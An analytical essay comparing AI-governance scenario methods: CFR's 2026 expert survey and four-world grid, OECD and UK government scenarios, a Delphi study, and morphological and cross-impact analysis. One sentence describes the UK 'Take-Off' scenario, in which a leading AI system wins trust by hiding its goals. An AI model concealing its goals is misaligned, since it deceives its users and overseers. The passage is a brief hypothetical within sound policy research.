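The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, built the most prominent recent grid for AI governance. Its 2026 project looks ahead to 2035 and examines how two uncertainties will shape the distribution of power among states: how many actors can build frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day), and whether countries govern it by common rules.

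| | Fragmented governance | Coherent governance |
|---|---|---|
| **Concentrated capability** | Contested Hegemony | Regulated Bipolarity |
| **Diffused capability** | Fragmented Multipolarity | Inclusive Governance |

The questionnaire, CFR's *AI and the Next Global Order*, defines the ends of both axes. Capability is highly concentrated if only two or three actors can build frontier systems and widely distributed if dozens can do so independently. Governance is fully coherent if all major countries follow common rules with enforcement mechanisms, and fully fragmented if each runs its own competing framework.

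These are sensible choices for a foreign policy institute because both matter a great deal to the balance of power and neither has an obvious outcome. The number of frontier developers depends partly on scaling laws, the pattern in which models improve predictably as developers increase their size, data and computing power. Segal notes in *The AI Balance of Power* that many leaders of frontier labs expect the pattern to hold. If it does, the best models should stay expensive to build, and few organisations will be able to afford them. Other institutes have chosen different uncertainties. According to Wolf (2025) in *Advanced AI Futures*, the Centre for Future Generations, for example, crossed the centralisation of AI development with the pace of progress.

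Two of CFR's scenario names break GO-Science's rule. "Inclusive Governance" sounds like an aspiration and "Contested Hegemony" like a threat. The names could have influenced the rankings, because respondents saw them in the questionnaire when they were asked to rank the four worlds from most to least stabilising.

### What the experts expect by 2035

CFR collected 362 responses between 30 April and 16 June 2026. Brandt and Segal, in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, report broad agreement on governance. On a scale from 0 to 100, where a higher score means more coherence, the mean was 32 and the median 29. More than 80% of respondents gave a score below 50, and 52% gave one below 30. (The slider in the questionnaire ran the other way, with full fragmentation at 100, so the average respondent must have set it at about 68.)

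There was no such agreement on capability. About 46% expected concentration and 54% expected diffusion. The answers clustered towards the two ends of the scale, with only 10% between 40 and 60. An average would be misleading because it would describe a middle position that few respondents held.

CFR's summary of the survey, published on 30 July 2026, attributes the split to two incompatible views of the technology. One camp trusts the scaling laws, and the other expects breakthroughs that make frontier models smaller and cheaper. This is a reasonable guess, but the survey had no question about scaling. Brandt and Segal also mention that respondents may have understood "diffusion" in different ways. Someone who counts every country with a good copy of a frontier model will see diffusion where someone who counts only original developers sees concentration. If that explains much of the split,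 the experts disagree less about the future than their answers suggest.

### Events that would move the world across the grid

The questionnaire listed seven events and asked how far each would shift the respondent's estimates if it happened within the next three years. Brandt and Segal report these results, with a dash where they give no figure:

| Event | Effect on capability | Effect on governance |
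|---|---|---|
| Serious AI accident | Over 60%: more concentrated | Over 70%: more coherent; 9%: minimal effect |
| Binding international treaty | 43%: more concentrated | Over 70%: more coherent |
| Conflict between the US and China | 53%: more concentrated | 53%: more fragmented |
| Nationalisation of a leading lab | Over 60%: more concentrated | — |
| Open-source release that matches the frontier | Over 65%: more diffused | — |
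| Shared computing coalition in the Global South | Over 65%: more diffused | — |
| Large protests against AI | 22%: more concentrated; 25%: more diffused; 54%: minimal effect | 44%: more coherent; 35%: minimal effect |

The treaty result for governance is close to true by definition, because a binding treaty is itself a common rule. However, Brandt and Segal were surprised that 43% of respondents expected a treaty to concentrate capability. They suggest that these respondents were thinking of nuclear arms control, where treaties limited the number of states with the weapon.

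The respondents judged what a serious accident would do if it happened. In its summary, CFR instead says that more than 70% consider such an accident "the most likely trigger for change". Someone could believe that an accident would unite governments and still think that a treaty between Washington and Beijing is likelier to come first. The result therefore doesn't show that nothing can be done until a disaster occurs.

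### Who gains leverage and income

Three quarters of respondents expect non-state actors to gain leverage over states by 2035. Nearly 70% think frontier labs and large technology firms will gain the most, ahead of armed groups, criminal networks and civil society. Only 5% expect domestic institutions such as courts and regulators to keep up with AI. If these institutions fall behind, respondents worry most about job losses, democratic backsliding and regulatory capture. They also expect standards to remain fragmented and think military use of AI makes war between great powers more likely. The largest group thinks that if a binding framework emerges, an agreement between the United States and China will have driven it.

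CFR has published two different figures on income. In the full results, "a little more than 50 percent" of respondents expect a few people in the most developed economies to collect most of the economic gains. In the summary, 68% expect the gains to go to advanced economies or to a small number of private actors. The questionnaire had separate answers for advanced economies and for private actors "regardless of geography". The summary probably adds the two shares together, while the full results give the share for advanced economies alone. If so, roughly one respondent in six chose private actors. The two answers call for different remedies. If rich countries collect the gains, poorer countries need better terms from them, but if a few firms do, even rich countries may struggle to tax those firms.

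The finding on the Global South has a similar problem. According to the summary, 64% say that poorer countries would benefit meaningfully only after developers fundamentally change how they build AI and move away from models that need enormous amounts of data, energy and computing power. The closest answer on the questionnaire is much milder, describing AI as a general-purpose technology that becomes "accessible at low cost" and lets countries skip stages of development. A respondent could choose that answer while expecting the same giant models to become cheap to rent.

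### Who answered

CFR recruited its respondents by email from its own members and from the Council of Councils, a network of foreign policy institutes, and does not present them as a representative sample. Of those who responded, 237 completed every section and 119 stopped after the first two, so the results on leverage and income come from about two thirds of respondents.

About 230 people also answered optional questions about themselves. Of these, 84% were based in North America, 5% in Europe and 3% in East Asia and the Pacific. Four regions had less than 1% each, so at most two respondents were based in Sub-Saharan Africa, for instance, and at most two in South and Southeast Asia. The doubts about the Global South therefore come almost entirely from people based outside it. By comparison, the 447 respondents to the Atlantic Council's *Global Foresight 2036*, another American survey about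 the next ten years, were citizens of 72 countries, and only about half were American.

Only 32% of respondents aged 65 or older expected concentrated capability, compared with 53% of those aged 50 to 64 and 61% of those aged 35 to 49. The oldest group made up 41% of those who gave their age, while 1% were under 35. Without the oldest group, about 57% of the remaining 129 respondents expected concentration, so the published 54% majority for diffusion depends on who replied. The disagreement itself seems to depend less on who replied, because no age group was close to unanimous.

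Respondents' expertise was also uneven. About 73% rated their knowledge of international relations at 4 or 5 out of 5, but only 39% did so for technical developments in AI. Their view of governance, on which they also nearly all agreed, therefore deserves more weight than their view of who will be able to build frontier models.

### The OECD's ranked corners

In October 2024 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) used another grid to discuss the future of global AI governance. The OECD (2024) chose "safety and responsibility" and "inclusion and access" as the axes because these were the main strands of the policy debate. The ideal scenario achieves both goals, the worst achieves neither, and in each of the other two, governments pursue one goal at the expense of the other.

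An expert group had spent its first year identifying and ranking more than 100 possible benefits, risks and policy imperatives, and its scenarios became a key input to the meeting (OECD, 2025). Over a day and a half, members first talked with non-members, business representatives and trade unions, then met on their own to consider what the scenarios meant for the organisation (OECD, 2024).

The OECD's grid has a best corner and a worst corner, so it serves a different purpose from CFR's. Comparing those two corners teaches little, because safe and widely available AI is obviously better than dangerous AI for the few. GO-Science suggests axes whose ends are not necessarily good or bad, and treats the design of an ideal future as a separate technique called visioning. The useful part of the OECD's grid is its two mixed corners, where a delegate has to decide how much access to give up for safety,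 or how much safety to give up for access.

The axes also describe choices more than outside events. How far the world's governments prioritise safety or access is largely up to governments, including those at the meeting. That departs from the intuitive logics rule that the user should not be an actor in the story. CFR's governance axis can have the same defect, depending on the reader. Whether the major powers agree on common rules is an outside condition for Norway to prepare for, but it is partly a decision for the United States. An American official who reads Contested Hegemony only as a forecast overlooks the United States' influence over whether it happens.

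### Separating the likely from the desirable

CFR asked what experts expect, and the OECD arranged its futures by what it wants. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025), a European study, used a policy Delphi to ask about both. In an ordinary Delphi, experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and answer again, usually moving towards a consensus. A policy Delphi uses the same rounds to bring out the range of opinion on a question that has no single right answer.

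In spring 2024, Ojanen and colleagues invited 203 specialists in European AI policy. Twenty-two answered the first round and 19 the second, with 12 taking part in both, so the panel had 29 members in all. For several statements about the future, the panel rated probability and desirability separately:

| Statement | Likely or very likely | Desirable or very desirable |
|---|---|---|
| Over ten years, AI will develop too fast for governments, leaving regulatory gaps | 81% | 0% |
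| By 2030, treaties or international bodies will provide robust global governance of AI | 28% | 86% |
| EU rules will hinder innovation and drive companies and talent abroad | 19% | 5% |

Ojanen and colleagues call this pattern a desirability-probability gap. It also appeared for citizen participation, which the experts considered desirable but unlikely. The gap is more useful to a planner than either rating alone because it identifies outcomes that people want but do not expect. Planners could at least use a scenario to work out what would have to change for those outcomes to happen.

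With 22 respondents, one person moves a result by more than four percentage points. Only two of the 22 worked in industry, which matters most for the last row of the table. The second round covered more specific policies, gave only general findings from the first, and included new people. The study therefore can't show whether the experts changed their minds after learning what the others thought, as two rounds normally would. The design was deliberate, but it makes the study closer to a pair of linked surveys.

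Still, a mostly European panel of AI policy specialists in 2024 and a mostly North American panel of foreign policy experts in 2026 both doubted that the major powers would agree on common rules and expected institutions to fall behind. The two panels may share some blind spots, but the pessimism in CFR's survey is not limited to CFR members.

### Corners that are harder to reach than they look

A grid with four equal squares suggests four equally reachable futures. Whether they are depends on how the axes influence each other, and CFR's percentages cannot settle that. Brandt and Segal show the individual answers as a scatter of points, but the percentages they report are for each axis on its own. If exactly 80% of respondents expect fragmentation and 46% expect concentration, simple arithmetic allows very different distributions across the four worlds:

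| World | If the two answers are unrelated | If everyone who expects concentration also expects fragmentation | If everyone who expects diffusion also expects fragmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contested Hegemony | 37% | 46% | 26% |
| Fragmented Multipolarity | 43% | 34% | 54% |
| Regulated Bipolarity | 9% | 0% | 20% |
| Inclusive Governance | 11% | 20% | 0% |

Inclusive Governance could thus be the expectation of one respondent in five, or of nobody.

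The answers about events give some idea of how the axes are connected. Most respondents think that a serious accident would concentrate capability, and most think that it would make governance more coherent, though the two majorities may not be the same people. Together, these results suggest that an accident would push towards Regulated Bipolarity. The answers about a conflict between the United States and China suggest that it would push towards Contested Hegemony. No event has published majorities for both wider diffusion and more coherent governance, but Brandt and Segal give no governance figures for the two events that most respondents expect to spread capability.

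There are reasons outside the survey to expect concentration and coherence to go together. Two governments can negotiate more easily than 50, and inspectors can watch three developers more closely than dozens. But diffusion could also encourage coherence, so the direction of the relationship is uncertain. When any of 50 countries can cause an accident that harms the others, all of them have a stronger motive for common rules, much as air travel gave every country an interest in the others' aircraft maintenance.

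Wright and Cairns's test removes axes that produce an implausible corner. It would not catch any of this, because all four of CFR's worlds are plausible. But a plausible corner can still need far more to go right than its neighbours do, so the test is best seen as a minimum. Once a pair of axes passes, planners should still ask what would have to happen for both conditions in each corner to hold at once.

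### Futures that fall off the edge

Roth and colleagues make a more basic objection to two-axis grids, arguing that each axis should divide all possible futures into two groups, with no overlap and nothing left over. Most scenario axes fail this test because they run between two chosen poles and leave out whatever lies beyond them. They tested a published grid on digital transformation and found that one axis ran from laissez-faire policy to a state that actively builds new industries, which excluded central planning.

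CFR's capability axis has a similar limit. It stops at two or three actors, so it excludes a world in which one company or government has a decisive lead. CFR evidently considered that possibility, since a later question lists American or Chinese dominance as an answer, but none of the four worlds describes it. The governance axis ends with each major country running its own framework. It excludes a world in which the major countries have no working framework and companies do as they like, which is a serious omission for anyone interested in governance gaps.

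Roth and colleagues set a very strict standard. An axis with a middle and two ends can work well, and a complete list of logical possibilities soon becomes too long to use. But their objection matters when the scenarios omit a future that the reader would have wanted to prepare for, and single-actor dominance is surely such a future.

Adding factors would help, and some methods can handle more than two. Ten uncertainties with two states each produce 1,024 combinations. In a grid built on two of them, each corner covers 256 combinations, and scenario writers describe only one of those.

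### Politics inside the countries

CFR's grid describes relations between the countries and firms at the frontier, but it has no axis for what happens inside a country. Futures that would be very different for citizens can therefore share the same position on the grid. Regulated Bipolarity could mean two powers whose elected parliaments oversee their AI programmes and publish the inspection reports, or equally two security services that have taken over the labs and agreed to leave each other alone.

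The word "actors" is also ambiguous. If it means countries, nationalising a lab may leave the number of actors unchanged. If it means companies, three firms in one country count as three actors, even though a single government can regulate, buy from or coerce all of them. More than 60% of respondents said nationalisation would concentrate capability. They may have expected a government to merge the labs, or they may have been thinking of the concentration of power, which the axis doesn't measure.

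CFR asked about domestic institutions separately from the grid. Respondents' chief concerns included regulatory capture and democratic backsliding, which the grid leaves out, since both can occur in any of the four worlds. The European Delphi points to another omission, resources for enforcement. 84% of its panel said that having enough of them was important for keeping EU regulation effective as AI changes, compared with 61% for a technology-neutral definition of AI and 50% for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under supervision. Two countries that sign the same treaty can therefore count as equally coherent on the grid even if only one of them pays for inspectors.

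A planner can keep CFR's grid and add a domestic question to each corner, such as who can overrule the labs or who in the country loses from the arrangement. Governments with different answers will probably behave differently when their agreement comes under strain.

### Coordinates without a duration

Like the British scenarios for 2030, CFR's four worlds don't specify how long they would last, so the same corner can include both a passing phase and an entrenched regime. Contested Hegemony might end with the next open-source release, which most of CFR's respondents expect to spread capability more widely. Or the leading powers might use their head start to control the supply of chips, so that no such release could catch up.

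The stability ranking in CFR's questionnaire does not fill this gap, because CFR told respondents that stability meant the likelihood of great power conflict, crisis and systemic disruption, not the survival of any particular order. A regime that scores well on that definition can still end within five years, and one that scores badly can last for decades, as the Cold War did, if every government that might leave expects to be worse off alone.

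## Combining many uncertainties and removing contradictions

A grid has room for only two uncertainties, but morphological analysis can handle any number. It lists the possible states of several factors and removes the combinations that contradict themselves. The astronomer Fritz Zwicky developed it in the 1940s, partly to search for new kinds of jet engine. A chef could plan a set menu in much the same way. Four starters, five main courses and three desserts make 60 possible dinners, but the chef doesn't have to check each one separately. Deciding that fish soup doesn't go with fish pie rules out three dinners at once, one for each dessert.

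### From 32 combinations to five

The Government Office for Science used the method in 2023 for its first set of AI scenarios, alongside the workshops its manual recommends. It chose five critical uncertainties (capability, access, safety, adoption and geopolitics) and gave each two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030, for 2<sup>5</sup> = 32 combinations in total. The team then tested each outcome against every other and dropped the combinations it considered implausible or incoherent. Thirteen remained, and experts voted for the five that seemed most diverse and informative.

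The method saves work because people judge pairs of states, never whole futures. Five factors form 10 pairs of factors, and each of these contains 2 × 2 = 4 pairs of states, so 40 judgements cover everything. If the team rejects one pair of states, the other three factors could still have taken any value, so a single rejection removes 2<sup>3</sup> = 8 of the 32 combinations. The same reasoning works for any number of factors *n* with *k* states each:

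| | Formula | Five factors, two states | Six factors, five states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combinations | *k*<sup>*n*</sup> | 32 | 15,625 |
| Judgements | *k*² × *n*(*n* − 1)/2 | 40 | 375 |
| Combinations removed by one rejection | *k*<sup>*n* − 2</sup> | 8 | 625 |

Moving from the smaller problem to the larger one multiplies the combinations by almost 500 but the judgements by only about nine.

A team can shorten the list greatly with only a few rejections. The four judgements below are invented for illustration and happen to leave 13 combinations, the same number as on GO-Science's shortlist. The later judgements remove fewer than eight combinations each because earlier ones have already removed some of the same combinations.

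| Rejected pair | Reason | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| High capability with open access | Only rich companies can afford to build the best models | 8 | 24 |
| High capability with close cooperation | Powerful AI starts an arms race | 4 | 20 |
| Close cooperation with poor safety | Governments that cooperate agree on safety standards | 4 | 16 |
| Poor safety with wide adoption | People avoid systems they cannot trust | 3 | 13 |

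None of the four reasons describes a real contradiction, though all sound sensible. Tom Ritchey, whose version of the method GO-Science followed, separates logically impossible pairs from very improbable ones and from those that somebody rejects on ethical or political grounds. A treaty that binds every state but has no members is impossible, whereas an arms race between countries that also cooperate closely is only improbable. A team that excludes the second pair is making a forecast rather than removing a contradiction.

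Checking factors in pairs can also miss a contradiction that involves three of them. In a well-known example from economics, a country can have any two of a fixed exchange rate, free movement of capital and its own interest rate policy, but not all three. Every pair would pass the check, so the impossible combination would stay on the list.

### The five futures of June 2026

The current British scenarios have six uncertainties because GO-Science gave labour displacement its own axis. The earlier set included it under adoption, although a firm can use AI heavily without dismissing anyone. Each axis now runs from 1 to 5, but GO-Science gives no new count of combinations. Four of the five scenarios are revisions of earlier ones, and the fifth, Augmented Growth, is new.

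The scores in the table are relative to what GO-Science considers plausible by 2030. A capability score of 1, for instance, still means AI much more capable than today's. A high development score means that many companies and countries compete and that people can easily get the best models. A high cooperation score means shared standards.

| Scenario | Who develops the best models | Cooperation between countries | Who receives the gains |
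|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | The US keeps a narrow lead, and open models have partly caught up (3) | Rivalry and trade controls, but no serious escalation (3) | Gains are small, and adoption is concentrated in well-resourced digital firms |
| Open Frontier | Many companies and countries (5) | Rival US and Chinese spheres of influence (2) | Many businesses, through cheap open models; China gains power over countries that rely on its systems |
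| Augmented Growth | Several US companies (3) | Allies share safety standards, with partial compliance elsewhere (5) | Most workers, through higher real wages, though richer and faster countries pull ahead |
| Transformation Economy | Two US companies (1) | Political alignment affects who can use the best models (1) | Asset owners and a minority of highly skilled professionals, with most profits going overseas |
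| Take-Off | A partnership between the US government and leading US companies (2) | An arms race as tense as the Cold War (1) | Asset owners and the remaining skilled employees, amid high unemployment |

(An annex gives Slow Burn a 2 for access, where the scenario itself has a 3.)

Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy are the most instructive pair to compare, because AI is equally capable in both. In Augmented Growth, people stay involved in most tasks and unemployment remains stable. In Transformation Economy, most firms automate many jobs that can be done remotely, unemployment rises to recession levels, and only half of those who lose their jobs to AI find another. AI capability alone therefore doesn't determine who benefits. But the two futures also differ on the other five axes, so we can't tell from them how much of the difference comes from shared standards, having more than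 two developers, or employers' choices.

The five scenarios also leave large gaps when compared with the Council on Foreign Relations' grid. Transformation Economy and Take-Off both resemble Contested Hegemony, and Open Frontier resembles Fragmented Multipolarity. Slow Burn and Augmented Growth fall between concentrated and widely spread AI development. None of the five combines strong common rules with either a concentrated industry, as Regulated Bipolarity does, or a widely spread one, as Inclusive Governance does. The comparison is rough because the British axis also covers prices and open models. Still, an official who tested a policy only against these five scenarios would not learn how it works when two or three developers operate under a strict international regime.

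The scenarios also leave out a future in which AI is very capable but few organisations use it. GO-Science admits that this could happen if access is restricted or if legal and regulatory barriers hold adoption back. But in its scenarios, adoption scores at least 4 whenever capability scores 3 or more. None of them covers a country whose laws keep powerful AI out of most workplaces, though that would be a governance regime of some importance.

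GO-Science partly makes up for this with a separate exercise in which officials ask how a sudden shock would change each scenario. One of its examples is universal support for industry safety standards, which nobody expects. Officials spend an afternoon considering this possibility, but they get much less detail than a full scenario would give them about who would write the standards and who would pay for the inspectors.

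### Putting the government back in

The scenarios describe what foreign governments do in some detail. The US government helps run the leading labs in Take-Off, for example, and China nationalises its AI sector. But the scenarios deliberately leave out British policy. The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), the report on the first set, called this "policy off" and conceded that it is implausible that the UK government would do nothing until 2030.

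Excluding British decisions from the scenarios is reasonable for testing a single policy, but it limits what the scenarios can show about governance regimes. Governance appears mostly as cooperation between countries, with little about regulators, courts and parliaments. The exclusion is also hard to maintain. In Augmented Growth, the allies who share safety standards include the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance to which Britain belongs, so that scenario seems to require a British decision.

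The Department of Health and Social Care has already put some domestic governance back into the scenarios. According to the Government Office for Science, the department assumed advanced AI and kept only three scenarios, Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. It then adapted the remaining uncertainties to health care. It defined security as whether governance can manage risk without making the country less competitive, and it broadened adoption to include whether the health system builds its own capability or comes to depend on one supplier's platform. These changes made the scenarios more useful to hospitals but removed the two in which AI progress slows.

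A planner who cares mainly about the regime can go further and add governance factors directly. The states in this example are invented:

| Factor | Possible states |
|---|---|
| Who holds authority | The companies; a national regulator; an international body |
| How binding the rules are | Voluntary; backed by fines; backed by loss of the right to operate |
| How hard the rules are to amend | The authority can change them itself; a parliament must pass a law; every member state must agree |

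These three factors describe 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 regimes. Adding the factors to the six British uncertainties would produce 421,875 combinations and require 672 judgements, which is too many for most teams. Treating the five finished scenarios as five states of one factor, the outside world, is much quicker. That gives 5 × 27 = 135 combinations and 72 judgements, few enough for a day's workshop.

The team might begin by rejecting regimes where companies or a national regulator hold authority but the rules need every member state's agreement, because only an international body has member states. This removes six regimes and leaves 21 in each scenario, or 105 combinations in all. The team might then decide that no international body could hold authority in Transformation Economy or Take-Off, where cooperation scores 1. This removes nine more regimes from each of those two scenarios and leaves 87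 combinations. The team should mark this second decision as a guess about politics, since it doesn't follow from the meaning of the words as the first does.

The amendment factor adds some information about how long a regime might last, which the grid and the British scenarios lack. But it covers only the formal procedure, not the switching costs that build up around a rule. A consistency check shows only that two states can exist together. To find out whether they would keep each other in place, planners need to score how strongly each factor influences the others.

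### Scores instead of contradictions

Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, made governance part of the analysis from the start. They described the future of AI with 14 factors, which ranged from the speed of progress to the region where advanced AI first appears. International governance could be weak, moderate or strong, and another factor covered safety standards inside companies. Four factors had four possible states and ten had three, which makes 4<sup>4</sup> × 3<sup>10</sup> = 15,116,544 combinations. (Kilian and colleagues count 47 states, but those in their calculation add up to 46.)

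They asked experts to rate each state separately for likelihood and impact. They collected 79 surveys on likelihood but only 42 on impact, which many experts found harder to judge. They averaged the ratings of every two states, and an algorithm then sorted 1,120 of these pairs into four groups with similar scores. The researchers chose the number of groups and turned each into a future:

- In Balancing Act, countries turn inward and advanced AI takes more than 40 years to arrive.
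- In Accelerating Change, technology companies become more powerful than states.
- In Shadow Intelligent Networks, many limited AI systems become capable by working together.
- In Emergence, an arms race ends in a sudden leap by a single centralised project. Experts considered it the least likely of the four and the most consequential.

Averaging the likelihoods of two states can't show whether they contradict each other. The experts rated the likelihood of strong international governance at 0.43 and of an arms race at 0.67, so the pair scores 0.55. If these ratings were probabilities, the pair could score at most 0.43, because two things can't be more likely to happen together than the less likely one is to happen at all. The score would be much lower if an arms race tends to destroy strong governance. Kilian and colleagues did run a consistency check, but their example of what it removed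 is a state paired with itself. Their four futures are therefore better evidence of what the experts worried about than of which combinations could exist.

The method's one real advantage is that it can keep combinations that people would have ruled out. In Accelerating Change, companies overtake states and blocs of countries compete for dominance, yet governance and safety standards are fairly good. Kilian and colleagues note that other scenarios seldom include this mixture. A panel looking for contradictions might well have found one here, though powerful companies sometimes want rules, if only to keep out competitors.

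### Four regimes for 2045

The British scenarios stop at 2030, with a few notes on 2040. OwnYourAI's *Four visions on the future of global governance, AI, and climate change*, a summary of an article in the journal *AI & Society*, describes a set that looks ahead to 2045 and makes the form of world government a factor in its own right:

| Global governance | Greenhouse gas emissions | AI |
|---|---|---|
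| Markets and powerful companies dominate | High | Unrestricted acceleration |
| Countries cooperate loosely through shared norms | Medium | Restraint |
| Countries cooperate through formal rules and organisations | Medium | Rapid acceleration |
| A world state governs | Low | Controlled, intensive use |

In the first of the stories behind the table, a security company takes over parts of the US armed forces and sells places in enclosed settlements with a stable climate. In the last, an elected world government decides which AI projects go ahead and uses AI mainly to remove carbon from the atmosphere. Neither world fits on GO-Science's cooperation scale. At the scale's highest score, countries still compete for strategic advantage but agree on shared standards. That may be as much as anyone can expect by 2030, but the stories are set fifteen years later, which leaves time for different kinds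 of regimes to develop.

Four forms of governance, three levels of emissions and four paths for AI allow 48 combinations, and the set covers four of them. Each form of governance appears only once, with one level of emissions and one path for AI, so a reader can't separate the effect of a world state from the effect of careful AI policy. A world state could burn coal for a century, but the only one in the set has low emissions, so a reader may conclude that central authority is good for the climate. For anyone worried about lock-in, a world state with high emissions deserves a scenario more than most other combinations.

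### How today's expectations remove surprising regimes

What people find plausible can change within a few years. In 2022, Kilian and colleagues' experts thought AI that could do a substantial share of intellectual work was most likely to arrive in 20 to 40 years. They rated arrival in under 20 years at 0.42, the lowest of the three options. By June 2026, the Government Office for Science was treating AI that matches an average person at most cognitive tasks by 2030 as a continuation of current trends. A panel that ruled out arrival in under 20 years in 2022 would have removed what is now the middle of the British range.

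Expectations about governance go out of date in the same way. A few years ago, a team using the three invented governance factors might have rejected the pairing of company authority with fines, since firms don't usually write the rules that the state punishes them for breaking. California's SB 53 now comes close to this pairing, because developers set their own danger thresholds and the state can fine them for ignoring their frameworks. An earlier team might also have ruled out mutual inspections between bitter rivals. But in 1959 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Antarctic Treaty, still in force, which bans military bases from the continent and lets each side inspect the other's stations. The treaty is a good reason to doubt the guess that no international body could hold authority in Take-Off, although Antarctica had far less military value than advanced AI has.

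The four invented judgements that cut 32 combinations to 13 would rule out Take-Off. The last one excludes unsafe systems that many people use, on the grounds that people avoid systems they can't trust, and Take-Off has a security score of 1 and an adoption score of 4. In Take-Off, people trust the leading system because it hides its goals, and anyone who waits is at a disadvantage in the arms race. GO-Science allows for this in its notes on how the uncertainties relate to one another, adding that many people may use insecure systems anyway. A team that turned the tendency to avoid untrusted systems into a strict rule would have lost the scenario with the worst outcome.

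Planners may also reject a regime because they find it hard to picture. Clayton (2026), in *From probability to plausibility in climate-risk scenarios*, proposes that a scenario's form affects how easily decision-makers can imagine and compare possible futures. This theory still needs testing, but it suggests why a panel might call a world government implausible when its members have only failed to imagine an ordinary day under one. Widely shared stories can have a similar effect. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) examines manifestos about AI risk and argues that their visions could narrow the range of governance policymakers consider.

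Using a language model to make these judgements may not help. *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (2024), a study of how human civilisation might look in a thousand years, used Anthropic's model Claude to assess which states of three global factors fit together. This left only three of 16 combinations. A model can judge 300 pairs quickly and without fatigue, but it is trained on what people have already written, so its judgements may reflect their assumptions about what is normal. Those assumptions are a weak reason to rule out 13 combinations when the scenarios are set a thousand years ahead.

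Sometimes planners remove a future because it doesn't suit their purpose. In 2023 the Government Office for Science left out largely favourable scenarios because most of the experts it consulted thought such outcomes would require government action. Three years later it added a scenario called Augmented Growth to balance risks and opportunities. Both decisions are defensible, but an official who used only the first set would have had no detailed scenario in which AI governance mostly worked. Other teams using the method, such as Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) in *Advanced AI*, make similar choices when they reduce a long list to five stories.

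A team can't keep every combination, and some are impossible. A sensible rule is to cross out a pair only when somebody can state the contradiction in one sentence and nobody can describe a way around it. Merely improbable pairs can go on a separate list, with the date and the reason, so that a later team can restore them. The final vote should also reserve one place for a regime that most of the panel doubts but nobody can rule out.

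## Testing whether a regime would sustain itself

Planners who want to know which AI regimes could become entrenched have to separate combinations of conditions that can occur from those that would sustain themselves. Morphological analysis doesn't do this, because it keeps any combination that isn't impossible. For example, it would keep a household in which nobody washes up but the kitchen is clean, since a guest could do the dishes one evening. The kitchen won't stay clean after the guest leaves.

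Cross-impact balance (CIB) uses scores to test whether a regime would sustain itself. Experts judge how strongly each state of one factor promotes or restrains each state of another, usually on a scale from −3 to +3. A scenario combines one state of each factor, and adding up the scores from those chosen states gives the total support for every possible state. The scenario is consistent when each chosen state has the highest total of all the states its factor could take.

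Gordon and Hayward introduced the first cross-impact method in 1968. Critics later objected that expert judgements were too soft a basis for the complicated calculations these methods required. Cross-impact balance analysis (CIB), which Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle of the University of Stuttgart developed in 2001, needs only addition and comparison.

### Adding up the pushes

Weimer-Jehle (2009), in *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis*, explains the method with five acquaintances who may each agree with a statement, disagree or be indifferent. That gives 3<sup>5</sup> = 243 combinations of opinions. Tom thinks highly of Helen, so her agreement adds 3 to his score for agreeing. Max's disagreement subtracts 2 from it. If Tom is indifferent while Helen agrees and Max disagrees, agreeing scores 3 − 2 = 1 and indifference scores 0. Tom will therefore not stay indifferent, so the combination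 does not sustain itself.

Only two of the 243 combinations pass. In one, everybody is indifferent. In the other, Nancy and Max agree and the other three disagree. Tom and Ray hold the same opinion in both, although neither influences the other directly. People who judged the pair on its own would have had no reason to expect this.

In general, let *z*<sub>*i*</sub> be the chosen state of factor *i*, and let *C*<sub>*ij*</sub>(*z*<sub>*i*</sub>, *l*) be its push on state *l* of factor *j*. The total for state *l* is

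θ<sub>*j*</sub>(*l*) = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *C*<sub>*ij*</sub>(*z*<sub>*i*</sub>, *l*)

and the combination is consistent if, for every factor *j* and every state *l* it could take,

θ<sub>*j*</sub>(*z*<sub>*j*</sub>) ≥ θ<sub>*j*</sub>(*l*).

A factor's consistency margin is the total of its chosen state minus the highest total among its other states. Tom's margin is 0 − 1 = −1. A scenario's margin is the smallest margin among its factors, so one badly supported state is enough to make the scenario fail.

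Schweizer, Jamieson-Lane and colleagues (2023), in *Pathways for socio-economic system transitions expressed as a Markov chain*, describe consistent scenarios as stable or self-reinforcing. Treating one as an entrenched regime is a further interpretation that neither they nor Weimer-Jehle propose. The scores don't measure how difficult a regime would be to replace or how many years it would last, and a regime could pass the test because everyone is content with it. A consistent scenario is therefore only a candidate for entrenchment, and planners have to look at the experts' reasons for the scores to judge whether it qualifies.

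### Two regimes from four factors

The following example is an illustration with invented scores. It has four factors with two states each:

| Factor | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A. Development of the best models | Concentrated | Spread out |
| B. Rules | Voluntary | Binding |
| C. Industry influence over the rules | Strong | Weak |
| D. Public pressure for regulation | Low | High |

Each code lists the states in this order, so 1112 means concentrated development, voluntary rules, strong industry influence and high public pressure.

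Each number in the next table is a score for how strongly the source's state 1 pushes the target towards its own state 1. The sign reverses if only one of the two is in state 2. For example, concentrated development pushes industry influence towards strong with a score of 2, and spread-out development pushes it towards weak with the same score.

| Source | Push on A | Push on B | Push on C | Push on D |
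|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Development | – | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| B. Rules | 1 | – | 1 | −1 |
| C. Industry influence | 2 | 2 | – | 2 |
| D. Public pressure | 0 | 1 | 0 | – |

Most of the scores represent the mechanisms of regulatory capture. The −1 represents the idea that people demand more regulation when they see only voluntary rules.

Of the 16 combinations, only 1111 and 2222 are consistent. In 1111, an industry-led regime, a few influential companies work under voluntary rules and the public is quiet. In 2222, a law-led regime, many developers with little influence work under binding rules and the public remains watchful. The totals for the industry-led regime are as follows:

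| Chosen state | Pushes it receives | Total | Total for the other state | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated development | 1 from rules, 2 from influence | 3 | −3 | 6 |
| Voluntary rules | 2 from influence, 1 from public pressure | 3 | −3 | 6 |
| Strong influence | 2 from development, 1 from rules | 3 | −3 | 6 |
| Low public pressure | −1 from rules, 2 from influence | 1 | −1 | 2 |

The regime's margin is 2, and public pressure is its weakest point. The companies' influence keeps people calm, but it only slightly outweighs the unease that voluntary rules cause.

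### After an accident

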